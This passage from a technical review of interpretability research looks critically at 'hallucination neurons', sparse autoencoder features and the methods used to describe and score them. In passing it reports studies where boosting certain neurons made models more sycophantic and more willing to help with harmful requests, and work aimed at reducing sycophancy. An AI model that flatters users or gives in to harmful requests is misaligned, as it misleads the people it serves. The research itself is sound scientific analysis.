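where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j$ is the vector that it adds to the residual stream per unit of activation. They averaged this over the words that contain the answer and trained a linear classifier with an L1 penalty to recognise false answers. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-neurons". There were between 1 and 35 of them per 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

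In six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, classifiers that used only the selected neurons correctly judged 70 to 84% of TriviaQA answers, compared with 56 to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They were also more accurate than the random-neuron classifiers on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, their accuracy ranged from 97% in Llama 3.3 70B to 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, where the random-neuron classifier did better.

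Gao and colleagues tested whether the neurons control behaviour by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3. With larger factors, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when a user objected and help with harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", and that hallucination is one form of it. However, the main results show these effects only for the selected neurons, so it is unclear how much tripling the activations of random neurons would change the models' behaviour. The selection also wasn't fully independent of the intervention, because the researchers set the strength of the L1 penalty partly by how well the model still answered TriviaQA questions with the neurons suppressed.

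Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the search in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Setting the selected neurons to zero in three of these models changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The earlier experiment measured compliance rather than factual errors, so this result doesn't directly contradict it. But the evidence for calling these "hallucination neurons" is still mainly that they predict hallucinations.

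The prediction also did not transfer well between subject areas. Vaddi and Vaddi selected neurons separately for general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. Their classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the area they were trained on and 0.563 in other areas. Transfer between law and science was better, at about 0.7 in both directions.

Vaddi and Vaddi count any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a wrong label for the sentiment of a financial news sentence, which makes their test harsher than it sounds. This may explain why some classifiers did worse than guessing in a new area. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions, which Vaddi and Vaddi take as a sign that the same neurons can signal errors in one area and correct answers in another. Both tasks ask the model to choose between two labels, so a simpler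 explanation is that the classifier may have learned which label the model gave. If the model's errors are mostly "yes" in one dataset and mostly "no" in the other, such a classifier would tend to mistake correct answers for errors in the second dataset, and errors for correct answers. The test on moral questions also had only 66 examples.

### Why an L1 penalty gives an unstable list

Both searches for hallucination neurons rely on the L1 penalty to choose among hundreds of thousands of neurons. When two neurons carry the same information, L1 can drop one of them, whereas an L2 penalty spreads the weight over both. Tiny differences between near-copies can therefore decide which one L1 selects. Suppose the activations of neurons A and B both rise by about 1 when an answer is false, but in one sample the average rise is 1.00 for A and 1.02 for B. To get a total effect of 1, the classifier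 needs a weight of 1 on A alone or 0.98 on B alone. If we ignore noise, L1 puts all the weight on B because that weight is smaller, while L2 puts 0.49 on A and 0.50 on B. If A has the slight advantage in the next sample, L1 will select A instead of B, but the classifier will predict almost as well as before.

An incomplete list also makes interventions harder to interpret. If the model uses both A and B but the list contains only A, setting A to zero leaves B's contribution in place. A weak effect could therefore mean that the list is incomplete, or that the model doesn't use these neurons for the behaviour.

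Vaddi and Vaddi measured the instability by training each classifier with five random seeds. The selected sets had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.467, so two lists of equal length would share about 64% of their neurons. The researchers see this as evidence that the neurons reflect a real signal rather than the random initialisation. The overlap is far above chance, but about a third of each list still changed between seeds. A classifier of this kind almost always has a single best solution for a fixed training set, so the seed presumably changed which examples were in the training set or where the algorithm stopped.

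### Five checks on the hallucination neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested the claim most directly in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They searched for hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They used questions from TriviaQA, BioASQ (a biomedical dataset) and NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine). As in the original work, they sampled ten answers per question and kept only questions the model always or never answered correctly.

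Detection worked again. Using only two to nine of 348,160 neurons, the classifiers had AUROCs ranging from 0.61 for MedGemma on NQ-Open to 0.97 for Gemma on BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues state that their advantage exceeds the original one on two datasets, but the two are measured differently. Theirs is the AUROC minus 0.5, while the original is the gain in accuracy over classifiers using random neurons, which already do better than guessing.

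They then applied five checks. Three of them concern the list from a single dataset:

- **Correlation.** They looked for unselected neurons whose activations closely track those of a selected one (a correlation above 0.7 in either direction).
- **Bootstrap stability.** They drew five new training sets at random from the original examples and repeated the selection on each. Each new set has the original size, but some examples appear more than once and about 37% are missing.
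- **L1 against L2.** They trained the classifier again with an L2 penalty and counted how many of the L1 neurons were among its top neurons, using lists of the same length.

The results for Gemma are below. The TriviaQA column comes from a separate run that selected ten neurons rather than nine.

| | Level that raises concern | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons correlated with an unselected one | above about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
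| Average Jaccard overlap between bootstrap lists | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| L1 neurons also in the L2 list | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

All three lists fail all three checks, though BioASQ only narrowly misses the stability threshold. In total, 19 of the 22 selected neurons have a close match that the classifier left out. We would expect this if L1 picks one neuron from each group of similar neurons.

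The correlation figure would be more informative if the paper reported how many *random* neurons also have a close match, since with nearly 350,000 candidates, many may have one. Cavus and colleagues also acknowledge that the thresholds are rules of thumb. The bootstrap result is harder to dismiss because it directly measures how much the list changes. For lists of ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 means that two lists share six or seven. Removing the L1 penalty may not be enough to make the lists stable. Zhou's list of fear neurons came from a vote between four rankings without such a penalty, and its overlap on resampled images was still only 0.59.

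Another check is to repeat the search on other datasets and in the other model. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists share four neurons, far more than two random selections would, and one of the four (neuron 4146 in layer 16) is also on MedGemma's list for BioASQ. The TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists share one neuron, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists share none, so no neuron is on all three of Gemma's lists.

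The classifiers transferred better than the lists of neurons. One trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, although the searches on the two datasets selected entirely different neurons. The information needed to detect a false answer must therefore be available from several sets of neurons. This helps anyone who wants to build a detector, but it weakens the case for treating any one set as the place where hallucination happens. However, at the original cutoff, the same classifier's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on true and false answers) was only 0.54, so a new dataset would require a new cutoff.

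### Does suppressing the chosen neurons do more than suppressing random ones?

For the remaining check, an intervention, Cavus and colleagues suppressed the chosen neurons or doubled their activations, and compared the effect with that of doing the same to an equal number of random neurons from the same layers. They used 500 questions per condition and five seeds. The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly.

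| Model and dataset | Unmodified | Chosen neurons suppressed | Chosen neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

The paper concludes that suppressing the chosen neurons has a statistically significant effect that suppressing random neurons does not reproduce. Its results only weakly support this. On TriviaQA, suppressing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and suppressing random ones lowered it by 1.4, a difference of five questions out of 500. On BioASQ, suppressing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random ones raised it by 1.8, which is twice as large a change.

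The significance test compares the suppressed model with the unmodified one, so it shows that suppressing these neurons has an effect, but not that it has a larger effect than suppressing other neurons would. The paper also gives no margin of error for the random neurons, so we can't tell how much their effect varies from one random set to another.

Accuracy fell in both models whether the neurons were suppressed or amplified, which is another problem for the claim that they cause hallucination. If they did, suppressing them should have raised accuracy and only amplifying them should have lowered it. This prediction is not entirely certain, because the study kept neurons with negative weights as well as positive ones. But slight damage from any disturbance would explain the results about as well as a special role for these neurons. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that such damage could account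 for the result, and they didn't measure the effect on the models' general abilities.

Detection therefore still works when the search is repeated, but the results do not support the claim of a unique location. Both repeat studies found only weak evidence that the neurons control hallucination. Neither repeated the original compliance experiments, so the effect on compliance could still be real.

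### Selecting neurons through a sparse autoencoder

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, used a different approach to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe on features from existing SAEs for these models to recognise sycophantic answers, then used the SAE's dictionary to translate the probe's weights back into the model's own coordinates. They selected the roughly 3% of coordinates with the largest weights and trained only the MLP weights attached to them.

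The paper calls these units MLP neurons, but they appear to be hidden dimensions, or coordinates of the residual stream. The researchers unfroze the weights that read from or write to a given coordinate, and each coordinate connects to every MLP neuron in the layer. The study therefore does not directly test the kind of neuron in the work on hallucination.

When the researchers trained the probe on different combinations of layers, the translated weights for layer 20 barely changed. For example, one coordinate had weights of 1.12, 1.13 and 1.11 in three versions. However, they used the same SAE each time, and a newly trained one might have learned different features.

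To see whether the SAE helped, O'Brien and colleagues also selected coordinates with a probe trained directly on the model's activations. The two probes had very different weights, but training the coordinates selected with either one had broadly similar effects. The table shows how often each model preferred the sycophantic answer on three sets of questions.

| Model and questions | Original | Selected with the SAE | Selected without it |
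|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, language research | 91% | 50% | 50% |
| 2B, philosophy | 90% | 50% | 54% |
| 2B, politics | 50% | 80% | 86% |
| 9B, language research | 99% | 83% | 80% |
| 9B, philosophy | 99% | 61% | 70% |
| 9B, politics | 74% | 86% | 92% |

With each selection, sycophancy fell on two sets of questions and rose on the third. The falls to 50% in the smaller model are ambiguous, because choosing at random between the two answers would give the same score. O'Brien and colleagues did not train a random 3% of the coordinates for comparison, so the improvements may come from the training data rather than the choice of units.

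## Are sparse autoencoder features easier to describe than neurons?

Researchers turned to SAEs hoping that each feature would respond to a single concept and so be easier to describe than a neuron. The verdict depends partly on how researchers write and score the descriptions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The *encoder* computes the features' activations, a list of mostly zeros called the *sparse code*. The *decoder* uses this list to rebuild the original vector. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with these formulas:

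$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector, $w_i$ holds the encoder weights of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and $b_i$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned constants. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the directions to compensate.

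In a small example, a model has the two-coordinate activation vector (1.8, 0.3), and an SAE has four features whose directions form two opposite pairs. The encoder weights equal these directions, each $b_i$ is −0.1, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Before the nonlinearity | ReLU | TopK (k = 1) | JumpReLU (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
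| code | (−1, 0) | −1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| recipes | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| poetry | (0, −1) | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ReLU, the decoder returns 1.7 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (1.7, 0.2). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38 and the total loss is 0.40. If every $b_i$ were zero, the SAE would rebuild the vector perfectly, but the loss would be 0.42. Because of the penalty, activations that are a little too small give a lower loss than exact ones.

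Two common variants avoid this. *TopK* keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty on their size. *JumpReLU* learns a threshold for each feature, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the others to zero. Its penalty usually counts the active features instead of adding up their activations. In the example, both variants drop the weak recipe feature and return (1.7, 0). This raises the error to 0.10 but leaves only one feature to interpret.

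### How a unit gets a description

The standard method for describing a unit and scoring the description works for both neurons and SAE features. Researchers give a language model, the *explainer*, the passages that activate the unit most, and it writes a short description. A second model, the *simulator*, uses only the description to predict how strongly the unit will activate on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

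This method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Most of the descriptions were poor. Bau Lab's summary, *Automated Interpretability*, gives an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. OpenAI's researchers also searched the same layer for directions that would score as high as possible, and these averaged 0.718. A search can therefore find directions much easier to describe than the neurons, but a high score doesn't show that the model uses them.

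*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced several scores that take less compute than simulation. In *detection*, a language model is given the description and predicts which passages activate the unit. In *fuzzing*, it predicts whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the unit. The two scores can disagree. If a unit responds to "Paris" only in articles about fashion, the description "the word Paris" should do well at fuzzing but worse at detection. When people rated 81 descriptions, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

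The public website Neuronpedia now lets people search 50 million units from dozens of models, partly by the text of such descriptions. These descriptions have several weaknesses.

**The examples that activate a feature most strongly may be unusual.** Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on these examples were concise but failed to cover weaker activations. Descriptions based on the whole range of activations covered more but were sometimes too vague. Testing a description only on other strongly activating examples doesn't reveal whether it covers the weaker ones.

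A feature may score low because the explainer missed its pattern, such as a shared word fragment or topic. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish such features from those with no coherent pattern, which also score low.

**Some units are easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them.** Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. In their tests, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher scores for descriptions of their effects on the output.

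### An illusion in BERT

A description can also be convincing on one dataset and wrong on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the sentences from novels, characters took out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

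The researchers then had pairs of annotators look for patterns in lists of ten sentences, without knowing which lists were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for single neurons, compared with 14% of the random lists. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns.

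These "neurons" are dimensions of the vector that BERT computes for a special token at the start of each sentence, not MLP neurons. Random directions in the same space did just as well, with patterns in 82% of the lists. The study is therefore only weak evidence that neurons are especially hard to describe, and a better argument against describing any unit, including an SAE feature, from the top examples in one dataset.

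SAE features can depend on the dataset too. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through an SAE with 131,000 features, 15% of the features never activated. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% stayed inactive. However, average explanation scores changed little when they used a dataset other than the SAE's training data, so dependence on the dataset may be less serious for typical features than for BERT's hidden dimensions.

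### The comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues made the best-known direct comparison. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. They first checked whether the features simply duplicated the model's neurons, by calculating the correlation between each of a random subset of features from the smallest SAE and every MLP neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of these features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

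Most features are therefore not copies of single neurons. They could still correspond to combinations of neurons, since the neurons in all earlier layers write to the residual stream.

To compare how easy the units are to describe, the researchers drew 100 features and 100 MLP neurons at random. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each and predicted its activations on other text. The features scored significantly higher on average. Features also did better than neurons from the layer just before the SAE in a second test, in which Claude 3 Opus rated how well the activating text matched the description.

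Drawing both groups at random prevents the researchers from choosing their best features, but the comparison may still favour features. It gives every feature the same weight, so a rare and very specific feature counts as much as one that is active in most sentences. If specific features are easier to describe, the average will overstate how well researchers can describe what the model does on a typical text. The SAEs also explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but no feature accounts for the rest. A block's neurons together account for everything it computes, including the parts that are difficult to describe.

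Paulo and colleagues also found that SAE features scored much higher than neurons. This could be partly because neurons are active more often, so the researchers tried counting only the most active neurons on each token. The neurons' scores rose but remained significantly lower than the features' scores.

### Better descriptions of neurons

The early results for neurons were partly due to weak explanations. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, a report from the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their two main changes to the method were to describe each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and to have a specially trained explainer write 25 descriptions each time and keep the one with the highest score.

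Generating several descriptions makes a large difference. Of five descriptions generated for neuron 8883 in layer 31, the best scored 0.86 and described word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". Another, "tokens with specific capitalized letters", scored 0.28, and the other three scored below 0.1. A researcher who had generated only one of those three might have concluded that the neuron had no clear meaning.

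On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The simulator had been trained on automatic descriptions, which could favour them, but they also scored higher with an untrained simulator, at 0.38 compared with 0.34. Keeping the best of 25 attempts could reward lucky guesses, but scores on fresh text were only about 0.04 lower. The project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

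Choi and colleagues did not score any SAE features, so their result does not show that neurons are as easy to describe as features. Their test also used the 20 passages with the strongest activations and only five random ones, while Paulo and colleagues sampled activating passages evenly from the whole range. A neuron can respond to one concept when it is highly active and to many others when it is weakly active. Such a neuron would do much better on Choi and colleagues' test than on Paulo and colleagues'. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

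SAE features still appear easier to describe than single neurons, but the gap is probably smaller than the first scores suggested. A fair test would give both kinds of unit the same number of attempts, describe positive and negative activations separately, and cover weak activations as well as strong ones. Arora and colleagues also argue that new dictionary methods should be compared with MLP neurons.

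Methods other than SAEs may also produce units that are easy to describe. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) builds features from groups of MLP neurons and reports that they perform about as well as SAE features on interpretability benchmarks. Neurons may therefore be hard to describe partly because researchers look at them one at a time.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

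A feature can have a clear description and still be misleading about how the model represents a concept. In *feature splitting*, several SAE features share one concept. A feature for mathematics in a small SAE might become separate features for algebra and calculus in a larger one. This can be useful, but Kim and colleagues point out that the division can also be arbitrary, with two features responding to different mathematical terms for no apparent reason. They show two features from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, numbers 13143 and 13256, that both respond to tokens starting with "sta". Each looks monosemantic, so scoring them separately would not reveal the problem.

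Chanin and colleagues identified *feature absorption*, in which a feature seems to track a general concept but fails to activate in certain cases, where a more specific feature activates instead. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". We would expect both to activate on "short", but the sparsity penalty favors activating only one.

Suppose the concepts "short" and "starts with S" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the model adds both when it processes the word "short". If a separate feature represents each concept, both are active at strength 1 and the sum in the penalty is 2. If the direction of the "short" feature instead includes the direction for S, the SAE can rebuild the same vector with that feature alone. The vector has length √2, so the sum is only about 1.41. The S feature then does not activate on "short", even though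 the model's activations still contain the information that the word starts with S.

The description "words that start with S" would now be wrong for "short", but the usual scoring methods would rarely detect the error, because they test a description on passages that activate the feature and on random passages that don't, and few of the random passages will contain "short". Finding such errors requires testing the feature on new text that fits the description. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble measuring these errors systematically. As a basic check, they showed that their Golden Gate Bridge feature responded strongly to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

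Absorption follows directly from the sparsity penalty, but the cause of splitting is less clear. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* found that models add neurons to a group to represent more specific concepts, so some splitting may reflect the model's own organisation. Whether SAEs find the same features when retrained, or equally describable ones in a random network, is a separate question.

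### Are the most active features the clearest?

An average over all features can hide problems in the few that contribute most. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined this by sampling over 28,000 features from more than 600 SAEs. They measured each feature's *dominance*, its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. Activation is very unevenly distributed. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active of its thousands of features accounted for 7.8% of the total.

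For each feature, a language model read the description and ranked three passages by how strongly they should activate the feature. One passage came from the lowest third of the feature's activations, one from the middle third and one from the highest. Random guessing would give the right order about 17% of the time. The table shows how often the model ordered the passages correctly for the three SAE variants introduced above, with features grouped by dominance.

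| SAE variant | Most dominant quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Least dominant quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 60.5% | 60.8% | 61.9% | 62.1% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 64.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% | 56.9% | 58.0% |

Across all SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The difference was statistically significant in five of the seven SAE designs, but not in JumpReLU, where it went slightly the other way. This suggests that giving every feature equal weight, as the comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet did, favours SAEs somewhat. A gap of about two percentage points seems too small to explain SAEs' whole advantage over neurons, although the two studies used different scores.

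Zhang and Wang interpret the result as hidden polysemanticity. The ranking test alone doesn't establish this, because a feature could respond to a single concept with strengths that no short description would predict. Their experiments with synthetic data test the interpretation more directly, because the true concepts are known. In 210 SAEs trained on such data, dominant features less often responded to only one concept.

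The dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as near-duplicates if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1). In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

Near-duplicate features can have different descriptions because the encoder determines when a feature is active, while the decoder determines what it adds to the model's activations. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven tokens in common. But their directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the activations made the model more likely to predict the word "aim" in most of the prompts tested. Zhang and Wang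 call this *feature sharding*. Someone who read only the descriptions would think the two features were unrelated.

### Describing features from weights

Descriptions based on activations depend on the choice of text and explainer, so some researchers infer a feature's meaning from its weights instead. The simplest method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, which shows which tokens the feature promotes. For example, the weights support Neuronpedia's description of one SAE feature as "references to neurons in brain-related contexts", because the tokens it promotes most include "neurons", "neuronal" and "cortical".

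Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, extend this idea with a method called *WeightLens*. It works on *transcoders*, sparse dictionaries that learn to reproduce what an MLP block computes from its input, rather than to rebuild one set of activations. The method has three steps:

1. **Compare the feature with the vocabulary.** Multiplying the encoder weights by the model's token vectors shows which tokens should activate the feature. Only tokens with unusually high values remain as candidates.
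2. **Look at earlier layers.** The dot product of an earlier feature's direction with this feature's encoder weights shows how strongly the two are connected. If the connection is unusually strong, the tokens that describe the earlier feature become candidates too.
3. **Test the candidates.** The model processes each token, and the description keeps only those that activate the feature.

The result is a list of tokens, which simple software reduces to their dictionary forms. The method needs no explainer or large collection of text. The researchers can also add the tokens that the feature promotes, but these are often noisy, and the method has no way to check them.

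On about 250 features per layer in Gemma 2 2B, these descriptions generally did better than activation-based ones on two measures: whether a language model could use them to write text that activates the feature, and whether the feature responded more to that text than to random text. Activation-based descriptions did better on a third measure, whether the feature stays inactive on unrelated text, probably because many features respond to a token only in certain contexts, which a list of tokens leaves out. The method doesn't need a language model to write the descriptions, but it still uses one to score them.

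The main limitation is coverage. WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In the two newer models, it worked least well in the middle layers, where more features depend on context. Activation-based descriptions of the features without a validated description also scored poorly. Current methods therefore work well mostly for features that respond to particular tokens, and many features that depend on context still lack a good description.

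## Do sparse autoencoders find a model's own features, and the same ones each time?

A feature with a clear description may not be one that the model uses, or one that a second SAE would contain. Nobody has the correct list of features for a real model, so the clearest test of whether SAEs find the features a model uses relies on synthetic data.

### A test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Each feature was a random direction, and each activation vector was the sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. The researchers then trained SAEs with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time, so the settings matched the truth. They counted a true feature as recovered if the direction of some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. They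 measured reconstruction by explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2},$$

which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the average.

They tested TopK, JumpReLU and two relatives of TopK. *BatchTopK* limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs rather than for each input, and *Matryoshka* SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. In the more realistic version of the test, some features were much more frequent than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features. The other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them frequent.

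Minimising reconstruction error favours frequent features because a feature that is active with probability $p$ contributes to the average error roughly in proportion to $p$. Here the probabilities ranged from about 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity. The rarest half account for less than 1%, so an SAE could miss all of them and leave less than 1% of the variance unexplained.

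Frequency is only part of the explanation. When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none and still explained about 67% of the variance. With 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, even random directions can rebuild a vector fairly well. The closest one typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with the vector, which accounts for 12% of its squared length, and the SAE can combine 20. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it strictly limits how many directions can be used for each input, which leaves less room for combinations that don't match the true features.

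The test may be too hard or too easy. It has 32 true features per dimension, whereas earlier synthetic studies used about two, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. Its features are also independent of each other, unlike real concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger synthetic test with correlated and hierarchical features. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it with 100 active features, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest match was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the other three, although those three still explained 84 to 89% of the variance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that a design with a more flexible encoder reconstructed its input better by exploiting interference between features, without learning the true ones.

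### Partly random SAEs on real activations

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE needs to learn its features at all to get good scores. They trained three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The features' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
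- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights stay random, so the SAE learns only the directions and the thresholds for activation.

In the paper's headline comparison, the random baselines score 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained SAEs score 0.90. The baselines score 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The table shows where these numbers come from and covers BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at a time.

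| Version | Explained variance | Interpretability | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The headline result combines the frozen decoder's probing score with the soft-frozen decoder's editing score. (The soft-frozen interpretability score is 0.88 in the text but 0.87 in the abstract, apparently because of rounding.) Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. "Match" is therefore too strong, but the gaps are much smaller than one would expect between learned and random features.

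The way the scores are calculated explains some of this. The interpretability score is a language model's accuracy at detecting which passages activate a feature. Half of the passages do, so guessing gives 0.5. Sparse probing uses only the best single feature for each concept, and among tens of thousands of features, some will do fairly well by chance.

Causal editing tests whether swapping some feature activations can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The researchers train a mask to choose which activations to swap, so this test also involves a search. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the rest. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 because it would preserve every other fact, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is poor. In the later layer of Gemma and in Llama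 3 8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so we can learn little about random features from the small gaps there.

### How much can a nearly frozen direction learn?

The soft-frozen decoder is the most successful baseline, and it is also the least random. Suppose a feature starts at a random direction $r$ of length 1, and a useful target direction $t$ is perpendicular to it. The feature can move to

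$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t,$$

which has length 1 and a cosine of exactly 0.8 with its start, as the rule requires. Its cosine with the target is now 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to any given target, so nearly every feature has this option. Several features can also work together. If four of them start in perpendicular directions and all move towards the same target, their sum has a cosine of 0.83 with it, because the random parts partly cancel and the shared part adds up.

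Korznikov and colleagues argue that the baseline can't learn meaningful directions. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of its random starting directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with an arbitrary target. The calculation is correct, but it only rules out a close match by a single feature. A feature with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a concept may be enough for a good description or a successful edit.

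Their own experiments with stricter limits partly answer this objection, because the scores were mostly preserved even when the directions could hardly move. If a feature must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, it can reach a cosine of only 0.31 with a target perpendicular to that direction. Under this limit, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

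The two decoder baselines have a fully trainable encoder, so they can learn when each feature should be active, which is all that the interpretability and probing scores depend on. The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for these two scores, and it does worse, with a probing score of 0.64 and only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that the usual scores can't validate a set of features, and weaker evidence that trained SAEs learn nothing meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues also present their result as a criticism of the evaluations rather than of SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests the scores on synthetic data, using deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one that contains the true features. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*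 that Chanin found several standard scores are noisy or fail to track how many true features an SAE has recovered.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Another way to test the scores is to randomise the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A random model has learned nothing about language, so its SAE features can't reflect learned concepts. Yet in many settings, descriptions of these features scored about as well as descriptions of features from the trained models. The gap in scores narrowed as model size increased.

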